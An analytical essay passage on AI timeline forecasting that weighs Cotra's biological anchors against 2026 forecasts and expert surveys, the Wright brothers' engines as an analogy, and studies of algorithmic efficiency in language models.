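A match with current expectations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those expectations are also forecasts and might be wrong in the same direction. The past six years have tested Cotra's trends but have hardly tested the biological part of the model. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 in about 2025 and would reach the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 in about 2028. Transformative AI did not arrive when compute passed the lifetime anchor's median, which is some evidence against that anchor.

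Alexander says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out too. His evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can do would take a skilled person. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model is trained, and a model trained on a short horizon might still learn to do long tasks, so METR's measurements don't settle which anchor is right.

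Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. Targets of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP are thirteen years apart if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but only seven years apart if it grows 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, any guess between 10^30 and 10^36, whatever its basis, would now give a date between 2027 and 2033. Alexander similarly finds that the forecast barely changes when he removes every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. If AI does arrive around 2030, the date will therefore be weak evidence about whether brains or evolution were the right guide. Biology did give forecasters a reason to look in that range, which still matters because a target of 10^60 would give 2056 even at the faster rate.

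Forecasters have since found other ways to set the target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that still measures progress in effective compute but originally used METR's task lengths to estimate how much was needed. The model forecasts a narrower event, when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for this event from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026.

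The same change has weakened Platt's law. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates given by a group of named forecasters. In 2023 and 2024 their dates mostly moved earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved later. Every forecaster who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These dates are not receding by a year every year, though the swings suggest that recent news strongly influences them.

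### The 2026 panel

Alexander says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that only people who expect present methods to fail still give distant dates. A broader group disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

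The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group thought 80% likely. The experts' conditional forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 25% chance of it arriving after 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median falls in the later 2050s, close to thirty years away.

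If the panel is right, Cotra's date was about right, and since her growth rate was far too low, her anchors must have been too low as well. Crox's date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's, although his definition is even more demanding because it includes physical work. He and the panel therefore disagree about the pace of progress or how far AI still has to go.

Short-term results favour the faster view. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year in January and wrote the next month in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those for software engineering already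 felt "much too conservative". Neither result shows that AI is as close to automating every other occupation.

### How to score the open forecasts

A fair score compares a forecast with a simple rule such as Platt's law, under which human-level AI is always thirty years away. The table shows how many years each forecast would miss by if human-level AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2045, with the error from Platt's law in brackets. It uses the middle of Moravec's range, 2033, and treats all the forecast events as the same.

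| Forecast | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 (2033) | 3 (12) | 2 (17) | 12 (27) |
| Kurzweil, 2002 (2029) | 1 (2) | 6 (3) | 16 (13) |
| Legg, 2011 (2028) | 2 (11) | 7 (6) | 17 (4) |
| Cotra, 2020 (2052) | 22 (20) | 17 (15) | 7 (5) |

If human-level AI arrived around 2030, three of the four forecasts would have been more accurate than the joke that it is always thirty years away. If it arrived in 2035 or 2045, only Moravec's would have been. Cotra's median is so close to thirty years that this comparison hardly distinguishes her forecast from the joke, so hers has to be judged by its probabilities instead.

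The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031. If it arrives by then, she scores 0.81, and if it does not, she scores 0.01. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. A single event can't show who was better calibrated, because things with a 10% chance do happen. Forecasts that can be checked every year are more useful for judging calibration. Cotra's forecasts for 2026, listed in a summary of her post on Planned Obsolescence, include a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts.

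Vinge's forecast is hard to score this way because he said only that he would be surprised by a date outside his range. Yudkowsky's present view is even harder to score, because if AI arrives in 2035, nobody will be able to say how much probability he had given to that year. Alexander does credit him with being right that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected.

The definition of the event can matter more than any of this. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 when asked when machines would do every task better than people, and 2116 when asked when every occupation would be automated. The 2026 panel dealt with this problem by having its members decide by majority vote when AGI exists. Moravec, Vinge and Legg didn't specify who would decide, so people who agree about what machines can do in 2030 may still disagree about whether those three were right.

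## What birds and aircraft show about anchoring to biology

Most forecasts based on the brain's computation are for dates that haven't arrived, so we can't yet use them to judge whether biology is a good guide to when engineers will succeed. For powered flight, we already know when they did. People knew from birds that flight was possible, and inventors tried for centuries to match them before Wilbur and Orville Wright succeeded at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo used this history to defend a version of the lifetime anchor, arguing that human-level AI might come soon after developers can afford to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime.

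### Why the brain's complexity is weak evidence

Sceptics often argue that human-level AI must be far away because the brain can do things that machines can't, a pattern of argument that Kokotajlo calls bogus. They point out, for instance, that people learn from far fewer examples than neural networks need, and that a damaged brain can reassign work to healthy tissue. They add that evolution took a very long time to produce these abilities and that nobody knows how to build them.

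He asks readers to suppose that AI needed only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. The human brain would still be complicated, efficient and hard to understand, because the simple design would have suited animals badly:

- A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth much harder.
- A childhood ten times as long would leave more time to be eaten or have an accident, so animals do better with some behaviour built in.
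- Natural selection tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so clever refinements accumulate at little extra cost.
- A simple brain without instincts might be very capable but have no particular urge to reproduce.

How much an observation should change the odds that AI is easy depends on how probable the observation would be if AI were easy, divided by how probable it would be if AI were hard. If evolution would produce complicated brains in both cases, this ratio is close to one, and seeing that brains are complicated should barely change the odds.

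Before 1903, a sceptic could have made a similar list for birds. Birds flap, respond instinctively to small eddies in the air, and steer without crashing. Buzzards soared without moving their wings, and few observers realised that rising air held them up. Aircraft designers had to solve steering, but they didn't need feathers or flapping.

To be convincing, a sceptic therefore has to show both that AI needs the missing ability and that researchers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about learning from few examples. In his sketch, an AI that ran companies or designed chips could not practise on millions of cases, because by the time a slow learner had enough experience, the world would have changed or its mistakes would have cost too much. Researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn from less data, and making them larger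 helps too slowly to close the gap. He thinks this would be a good argument if its claims were true, but he had not verified them and some seemed false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control. Aircraft did not need the efficiency, and inventors solved control within a few years.

All this weakens one reason for expecting AI late, but it isn't a reason to expect AI early. He turned to the history of engines for such a reason.

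### Engine power and the date of the first flight

Kokotajlo imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who thinks flight depends mainly on the power and weight of engines. The optimist expects inventors to work out the remaining details within a few years of building an engine that delivers as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. A doubter replies that nobody knows which variables matter, and that people may have to search through designs as slowly as evolution did.

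He began writing with only a hunch that power-to-weight was the key variable. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its power-to-weight ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mainly from before 1910. The graph shows the ratio improving over time and powered flight arriving at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but that the decade in which it happened depended on engpines reaching a sufficient power-to-weight ratio. He calls this weak evidence about AI, and thinks it would become strong evidence if flight proved typical of attempts to build what nature already had.

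Kokotajlo lists several problems with the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the engine is perhaps half of that, so those points should be somewhat higher. The value for muscle comes from one species of bird, but Kokotajlo thought the graph would look basically the same if that value were doubled or halved.

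That is reasonable for a graph covering the whole history of engines, but a factor of two matters for dating when engines matched muscle. *Small deviations in kinematics and body form dictate muscle performances* compares three studies of pigeons flying at similar speeds, which found that the main flight muscle delivered 108, 207 and 273 watts per kilogram. The table compares these figures with those for engines of the period, in the same units.

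| Power source | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Pigeon flight muscle, three studies | 108, 207, 273 |
| Steam plant for Samuel Langley's model aircraft, 1894 | About 280 |
| Engine the Wrights calculated they needed | 73 to 82 |
| Engine the Wrights flew with, 1903 | 110 to 140 |
| Charles Manly's engine for Langley's full-size aircraft, with cooling water | About 400 |

Leonard Hobbs, an aircraft-engine designer, puts the Wrights' engine at about 12 horsepower and 140 to 180 pounds in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971). The weight range is wide partly because it isn't always clear from the records whether a weight includes the radiator, water and fuel. According to Air Facts Journal, the Wrights had calculated that 8 or 9 horsepower from a 180-pound engine would be enough. *The "Air-Runners"* lists Langley's steam plant at 1.1 horsepower and 6.4 pounds, and AviationPros'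 *Past Contact! Mechanics in Aviation History* lists Manly's engine at 51 horsepower and about 207 pounds.

The Wrights' engine roughly matched the lowest figure for pigeons but reached only about half the highest. Langley's small steam plant had passed all three figures by 1894, though it could not have carried a person and the model it powered flew for only about 90 seconds before running out of steam. The date of "parity" therefore depends on the bird study and the engine, and a forecaster could place it anywhere from the early 1890s to a few years after the first flight. That uncertainty of ten or fifteen years is small compared with the centuries people had spent trying to fly, so the claim about the decade still holds, but the near-exact match on the graph deserves less weight.

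### Langley's engine and the Wrights' gliders

Langley's full-size aircraft had a far better engine than the Wrights', but the Wrights flew first, so power was not enough. Langley was also the head of the Smithsonian Institution and had already flown an unmanned steam-powered model in 1896. According to Google Arts & Culture, his aircraft's engine, designed by Manly, had the best power-to-weight ratio of any engine in the world until 1906, at 2.4 pounds per horsepower. That is about 680 watts per kilogram, which is higher than the figure in the table, evidently because it leaves out some of the installation's weight. Even by the table's figure, the engine was about three times as powerful for its weight as the Wrights' engine.

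Langley's aircraft crashed on both attempts, on 7 October and 8 December 1903. *Langley Aerodrome A* explains that he had concentrated on the engine and simply enlarged his model, although its structure and controls did not suit a larger machine. The model weighed 24 pounds and the full-size version over 600, according to *Manned Flight Attempts*. Jakab, a curator quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, says Langley did not grasp how much faster the loads on a structure grow than its size. The tail could move only up and down, and the rudder sat in the middle of the fuselage, where it had little effect.

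The Wrights worked in the opposite order, starting with control and leaving the engine for later. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who studied storks, had made the first successful hang gliders in the 1890s and died in 1896 after losing control of one. The Wrights decided that control was the basic problem. According to Hobbs, they relied on gravity for power as long as they could, learned on gliders, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and put off the engine until they knew what the aircraft needed. In September 1901 Wilbur told an audience of engineers that suitable engines already existed, and that several builders had made working motors weighing no more than nine pounds per horsepower (at least 180 watts per kilogram).

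Once the brothers needed an engine, they built one quickly. They started shortly before Christmas 1902 in a small workshop with one employee, and the engine ran in February 1903. They had aimed for 8 horsepower and got about 12. Over the next two years they progressed from a flight of 59 seconds to flights that they could steer in any direction and that lasted until the fuel ran out. They made this progress with a second engine of much the same design, which never gave more than 21 horsepower.

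The engine was easy for the Wrights in 1903 because car makers had spent the previous decade improving engines. Hobbs notes that four-cylinder engines like theirs were only just coming into general use, and that the first few had gone into production as early as 1898. The brothers also relied on aluminium casting, which car makers had begun to use for engine parts. An equally gifted pair in 1870 might have built a superb glider but found no suitable engine for it.

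Langley's failure therefore shows that enough power doesn't guarantee flight, but it fits Kokotajlo's claim about who would succeed and when, since the Wrights flew nine days after Langley's last crash. A proper test of the claim would require knowing how long flight would have taken without them. The best clue is that Alberto Santos-Dumont, who had not seen the Wrights fly, flew a much cruder aeroplane with a 50-horsepower engine in Paris in 1906. That suggests a delay of a few years, during which lighter engines partly made up for poorer design.

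Knowledge of flight was improving at the same time as engines, so the timing doesn't show that engines alone determined when powered flight arrived. Lilienthal's gliders, the Wrights' wind tunnel and the modern petrol engine all appeared within about fifteen years. If gliding had matured in 1860 and engines in 1900, or the other way round, we could tell from the date of the first powered flight which had been holding inventors back. Because they matured together, the actual date of 1903 is consistent with either explanation.

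### Whether anyone could have picked the variable beforehand

Kokotajlo regards his hunch as a successful prediction, since he had it before he saw any data. He did not know how engines had improved, but he knew that aeroplanes have engines and fixed wings, and roughly when they appeared, which someone in 1880 would not have known. Yudkowsky's warning that hindsight can enter through the choice of method applies to this hunch as much as to Cotra's model.

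People at the time recognised that power mattered. Langley spent years on his engine, and in the 1890s the inventor Hiram Maxim built an enormous flying machine with two steam engines that, according to Air Facts Journal, weighed only a pound per horsepower. That figure probably leaves out the boiler, but Maxim still had more than enough power, and his machine never flew properly. Both men failed after treating power as the central problem, and the Wright brothers, who treated it as secondary, succeeded. A forecaster who had asked the leading experimenters which variable mattered most would have got different answers.

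A defender can reply that the Wrights treated power as secondary only because other people had nearly solved it. Control looked like the hard problem in 1900 and took them about three years, as the optimist predicted. This account is fair, but it relies on knowing that control would be solved so quickly, and Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides without mastering it.

The more serious difficulty is that the Wrights didn't need the figure from birds. Once they had data from gliders and the wind tunnel, they could calculate the engine power they needed from the weight and drag of their own design. Biology might have helped someone forecasting in 1880, before those data existed, and AI forecasters are arguably in that position now. But the forecaster in 1880 would have had two advantages. Muscles and engines both deliver mechanical power, which can be measured in the same units, whereas Carlsmith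 could estimate the computing power equivalent to the brain's only to within about four orders of magnitude. There was also a physical reason to expect the values for birds and aircraft to be similar.

### What power-to-weight could and could not determine

An aircraft in level flight keeps losing energy to drag, and its engine has to replace it. The power that the engine must deliver for each kilogram of its own weight is

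p = g × v / (f × η × L/D)

g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 metres per second squared), v is the speed, f is the engine's share of the total mass, η is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into thrust, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. With round numbers for an early aeroplane (14 metres per second, a quarter of the mass in the engine, a propeller that is 70% efficient and a lift-to-drag ratio of 8), the engine must produce 98 watts per kilogram of its own mass.

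The same relation holds for a cruising bird, with muscle in place of the engine and flapping wings in place of the propeller. Birds and early aeroplanes obeyed the same law of physics and had broadly similar proportions, so it is not surprising that both needed about 100 watts per kilogram. *Dipteran flight diversity is shaped by aerodynamic constraints, scaling, and evolutionary trade-offs* (2026) cites a similar range for insect flight muscle, 80 to 120 watts per kilogram. Nobody has an equivalent equation for intelligence that would explain why a brain and a neural network should need similar amounts of computation.

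The equation also shows how knowledge changes the requirement. If the designer can achieve a lift-to-drag ratio of only 4, the engine must deliver 196 watts per kilogram. A ratio of 16 lowers this to 49. Yudkowsky says forecasters lack such a function for AI, one that gives the hardware required at each level of knowledge. For flight, the requirement kept falling after 1903. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best delivers about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross aircraft across the English Channel. Modern materials and a better understanding of wings made this possible with far less power per kilogram than the supposed threshold.

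Kokotajlo thinks the analogy favours early AI mainly because more power can make up for less knowledge. He argues that ample power makes a working design much easier to find, though it does not rescue a bad one. He says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. His example of a design that would work was a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip, but he later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable. This does not refute his general point, since surplus power does widen the choice of designs. But Langley made the same mistake when he built an aircraft with an adequate engine and inadequate control.

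### How aircraft support the objection

Aircraft differ from birds much as Yudkowsky expects thinking machines to differ from brains. In Live Science's *The Flaws of Human Flight*, the aerospace engineer Sergey Shkarayev explains that flapping is so complex that designers found it much easier to combine a propeller, which no bird has, with fixed wings like those of a soaring bird. Birds still manoeuvre far better. A barn swallow can roll at more than 5,000 degrees a second, compared with about 720 for the A-4 Skyhawk, an aerobatic jet.

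Aircraft still cannot manoeuvre as well as birds, so manoeuvrability would have been a bad benchmark for predicting when the first aeroplane would fly. Energy efficiency would have been nearly as bad. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared nine flying machines with the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. One measure was how far each could move a kilogram of its own mass on one joule.

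| Flyer | Metres per joule for each kilogram (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 0.042 |

The Wright Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than the albatross, and the 747, which entered service decades later, was still between two and eight times less efficient. If engineers had needed to match the albatross's efficiency, nobody would have flown yet. Yudkowsky's argument about the brain's 20 watts has the same form, but for flight we know the outcome. A forecast based on one natural quantity gave about the right decade, while one based on efficiency, which was equally easy to measure, gave no date.

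The size of the gap also depends heavily on the measure. When AI Impacts compared distance per unit of energy, ignoring mass, the butterfly beat the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. That machine was a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. According to a calculation in *flights of wonder*, a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. This measure favours small fliers, which are no use for carrying passengers.

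The comparison's compilers consider its results weak evidence of what engineers or evolution could achieve. They chose the cases informally and could no longer remember why they had picked some of the aircraft. They also note that none of the animals or machines was shaped purely for efficiency. An albatross's body, for example, has to do much besides fly.

These figures partly support Karnofsky's defence of anchors as bounds. The Wrights succeeded with a machine that was worse than birds on almost every measure, so engineers can achieve a first success before they equal nature's design. But his bound also assumes that having enough of the anchored quantity makes success probable, and Langley failed with more than enough engine power.

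### What a fair survey of other cases would measure

Flight may also be unusually easy to copy, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. It is also a single example, chosen partly because it is a well-known success, so it can't establish how attempts to copy biology usually go.

Cotra's report drew on a wider set of comparisons between natural and human designs when it allowed the first transformative model ten times the brain's computation. Those comparisons measure how good an artefact is, not when the first useful one appeared. Flight also supports Alexander's point that such ratios change over time, since the gap in energy efficiency between aircraft and albatross was a factor of about fifty in 1903 and less than four for the 747. The first transformative model will presumably be more like the Wright Flyer than an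 airliner. If Cotra had allowed a factor of fifty instead of ten, her neural-network targets would have risen about eighteenfold, delaying her forecast date by roughly three years at the slower pace her assumptions imply. This calculation is meant only to show how sensitive the date is to the chosen factor, because energy is a loose stand-in for computation.

AI Impacts planned a broader study of evolved and engineered solutions to the same problems, but lists it as in progress, with no results. To test the anchoring method, such a study would have to choose its cases before checking how they turned out, and include problems that engineers have not solved. Moravec's reptile-level robot should be included, because it wasn't built by the date he predicted even though the hardware was available by then.

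Nuclear fusion offers a similar comparison, with the sun as the natural example. Experimental reactors have heated gas to several times the temperature of the sun's core since the 1980s, and researchers have spent the decades since learning to confine it. A forecaster who had treated temperature as the key variable would have expected fusion power far too early. Physicists could have prevented this mistake because they had known since the 1950s that density and confinement time also matter. For intelligence, however, no established theory specifies what is required besides computation.

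For each case, the researchers would need to record every variable that informed people at the time considered important, not just the one that later fitted. If inventors in 1880 could have named five plausible variables, a match between one of them and the natural value at about the right time is much less impressive than if there had been only one candidate. The study would also need to define success the same way in every case, because the Wrights' 59 seconds in the air counts as flight, but 59 seconds of useful work by a language model does not count as human-level AI.

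The delay between matching the natural value and succeeding should be measured both in years and as a multiple of that value. The Wrights flew with between 0.4 and 1.3 times the power-to-weight of pigeon muscle, depending on which study and engine weight are used. Engines improved so slowly that tripling their power-to-weight could take a decade or more. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so it would triple in about six months. If the usual delay comes from waiting for the key variable to rise well past the natural value, AI developers should get through it quickly. Faster computers would shorten the delay much less if it comes from the years people need to try designs and learn from their failures, as the Wrights did with their gliders.

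## Whether insight or computation is the bottleneck

Researchers can study whether computation or insight has limited AI progress by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. The same question is harder to study for powered flight. We can't tell from the date of the Wrights' first flight whether inventors had been waiting for better engines or better ideas.

Cotra's model assumes that new ideas halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky thinks the most important ideas produce results that older methods could not have produced on any computer people could build. If he is right, a steady rate of halving is a poor basis for a forecast, because the next such idea might remove most of the remaining requirement at once, or AI might stall until somebody has it.

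Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a function that helps to state the disagreement exactly. Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with C operations of training, and a new method reaches the same level with C / f(C). The gain f(C) might behave in any of these ways:

- It is the same at every scale. If f is 4, the new method always needs a quarter of the computation, which is a true discount.
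- It grows with C, so the new method is worth little in a small experiment and a lot in a large training run.
- It becomes infinite above some level of performance, because the old method stops improving before it gets there.

In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra separates steady progress from "breakthrough" progress, which takes a transformative model from practically impossible to feasible. But the trend she extrapolated describes only steady progress.

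### Two backtests

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky applies Cotra's discount, which halves the computation needed every two to three years, to past systems. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 came out in 2019 and uses the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. By that rate, techniques from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in 2015, three or four halvings after 2006, so the methods of 2006 should have been able to do the same with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation.

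Yudkowsky finds both conclusions very hard to believe. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, and they could not yet train one with a dozen. Yet Cotra's rate implies that they could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation.

Cotra replied in the comments that she defines the requirement differently. She imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's that starts work in a given year with unlimited money and two to five years to spend it, and asks how much computation it would have to buy. By that definition, she thought good researchers could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the exact ratios.

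This makes her claim easier to defend but harder to test. A team with five years to think might invent some of the missing techniques itself, so an experiment limited to the methods of 2006 could not refute the claim. Kokotajlo suggested that her rate is an average of slow, steady progress and occasional breakthroughs. He accepted that this makes dates hard to predict, because they depend heavily on when the breakthroughs come.

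There is now good evidence on the language backtest. Before 2017, many language models used the LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2017's training runs, a Transformer needed about 77 times less computation than an LSTM. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the gain at 20 to 50 times. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and GPT-2 was larger than the typical 2017 model, so an estimate of a twofold gain is at least ten times too low.

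Yudkowsky was therefore right that the discount fails this test. But enough computation could still make up for a hundredfold penalty. GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and a hundred times that is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 a year later. In practice an LSTM would have done worse than this, because it has to process words in order, which makes it hard to spread the work over many chips.

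Nobody seems to have run the Go backtest. The best programs of 2006 had just begun to choose moves by playing out many random games, and their successors reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo overtook them by adding deep networks. A programmer in 2006 could also have written a program that would, in principle, play perfectly by searching every line of play, though no computer could ever finish the search because Go has about 10^170 legal positions. Counting that program as a 2006 method would make the gain from later ideas absurdly large, but excluding it means someone has to decide which methods count.

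Cotra's main evidence came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured a 44-fold efficiency gain in matching a result that AlexNet had already achieved. Hernandez and Brown warned that counting the progress that made such a result possible at all would give an "astronomically larger" factor, and that methods might often improve faster before anyone has achieved a capability than afterwards. Nobody has yet built transformative AI, so their argument is a reason to expect faster progress than they measured, whereas Cotra assumed slower progress.

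### What chess programs show

Old chess programs still run, so researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano described experiments that compared Fritz, the winner of the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with a version of the modern program Stockfish. He chose a version without a neural network so that training computation would not confuse the result.

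With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation than the winner. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less on computing. By this measure, hardware contributed more than software. The 50-fold software gain over some twenty years means that the computation needed halved about every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumes.

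Christiano found that software looks far more important if the target is instead the playing strength of 2015, "because you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". For the same programs over the same twenty years, new ideas appear to reduce the computation needed only modestly when old programs could already reach the target, but appear indispensable when they could not.

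Charlie Steiner, another commenter, offered a toy model of why this happens. A fixed chess program gains rating points more and more slowly as its computation grows, while better software adds them at a steady rate. Ignoring all constants:

rating = log(log(computation)) + t

If computation grows exponentially with time t, then log(computation) is t, and the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware therefore matters most in the early years and software later. Steiner judged the shape of the curve by eye and did not expect it to hold for other problems.

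Shulman pointed out that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software research consists of adapting to larger machines. Steiner answered that modern Stockfish beats older programs on equal hardware, except on computers with too little memory to load it. In chess, at least, most of the gain from ideas could have come much earlier if somebody had thought of them.

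### The range in which an algorithm can use more computation

Xu suggests that each algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps. This would explain why faster hardware can replace better ideas in bringing old chess programs up to the level of the 1995 champion, which is within their range, but not up to the strength of 2015, which is outside it.

Yudkowsky gives a good example of a field whose methods could make little use of more computation. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how customers would rate films. The leading entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. Today a team might spend the same computation on one larger model, but at the time wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work, so averaging many models was about the best use anyone had for extra computation. Yudkowsky argues that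 people could have guessed early on that support vector machines, a popular method of the period, would never produce AGI, because their answers would not keep improving with more computation.

Deep learning is the first approach in this history that has kept improving as developers added computation over many orders of magnitude. That supports Cotra's decision to build a forecast on it. But it also means that a forecaster in 2005 had no such trend to extrapolate, and that the idea that created the trend contributed far more than halving the required computation every few years would have.

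Xu would extrapolate across a change of algorithm by converting each year's computation into its equivalent in 2020 FLOP, using a ratio that improves smoothly. Kosoy asked what that unit means. If 2020 methods can't reach some level of performance at any realistic scale, no meaningful number of 2020 FLOP corresponds to that level.

Her objection applies to every forecast that uses effective compute. A researcher can compare each method with the one just before it, at a scale where both work, and multiply the gains together. The product may grow smoothly for decades, but it no longer measures what the first method could have done with more hardware.

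### Studies of language models

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it, Ho and colleagues used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, that is a roughly 22,000-fold reduction. They also tested whether newer methods improve more steeply with scale, and concluded that the effect was negligible. On that view, new ideas reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any scale, though the factor is much larger than Cotra assumed.

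Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion by running experiments. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9 because their effects overlap. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

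They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and compared how fast each improved. If the part of each model's error that training can remove falls as a power of computation, with exponents β for the Transformer and α for the LSTM, the gain is

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its exponent was larger. With equal exponents, the advantage would have been constant. It rose from a factor of about 8 at the easier of two error thresholds to 29 at the harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical large training run of 2023, the advantage is a factor of 352.

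The other important change was in how researchers divided computation between a larger model and more training data. They had put too much into model size until a 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, showed that the two should grow together. This brought a further 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023. Everything else contributed about 2.6-fold, for a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. The two main changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale (an earlier account of the work gave 91%). For someone training at 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of ideas brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips.

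This result partly supports both sides. Progress came mostly from very few ideas, and forecasters can't expect such ideas to arrive at regular intervals. But those ideas raised efficiency because computation grew about fourfold a year, so steady growth in computation could by itself have produced much of the steady rise in measured efficiency.

The rate also depends on the baseline. If developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more computation than the last, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The table shows how far published rates differ.

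| Estimate | What it describes | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, against LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models | About 2.7 times |

More recent reviews give higher estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about 6 a year for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. The estimates vary with the task, the scale and the starting point, so ideas don't seem to reduce the computation needed by a single factor. If they did, better data should bring the estimates closer together.

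The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The work also covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training computation, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithmic progress that all developers shared. But it also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, so a company's private methods can matter more than several years of public research.

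Lists of known improvements may miss some algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that five well-known refinements together give less than a 1.5-fold gain. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* cites Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with roughly a tenth of their computation, and no algorithm in its paper obviously explains why.

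### How far ideas depend on computation

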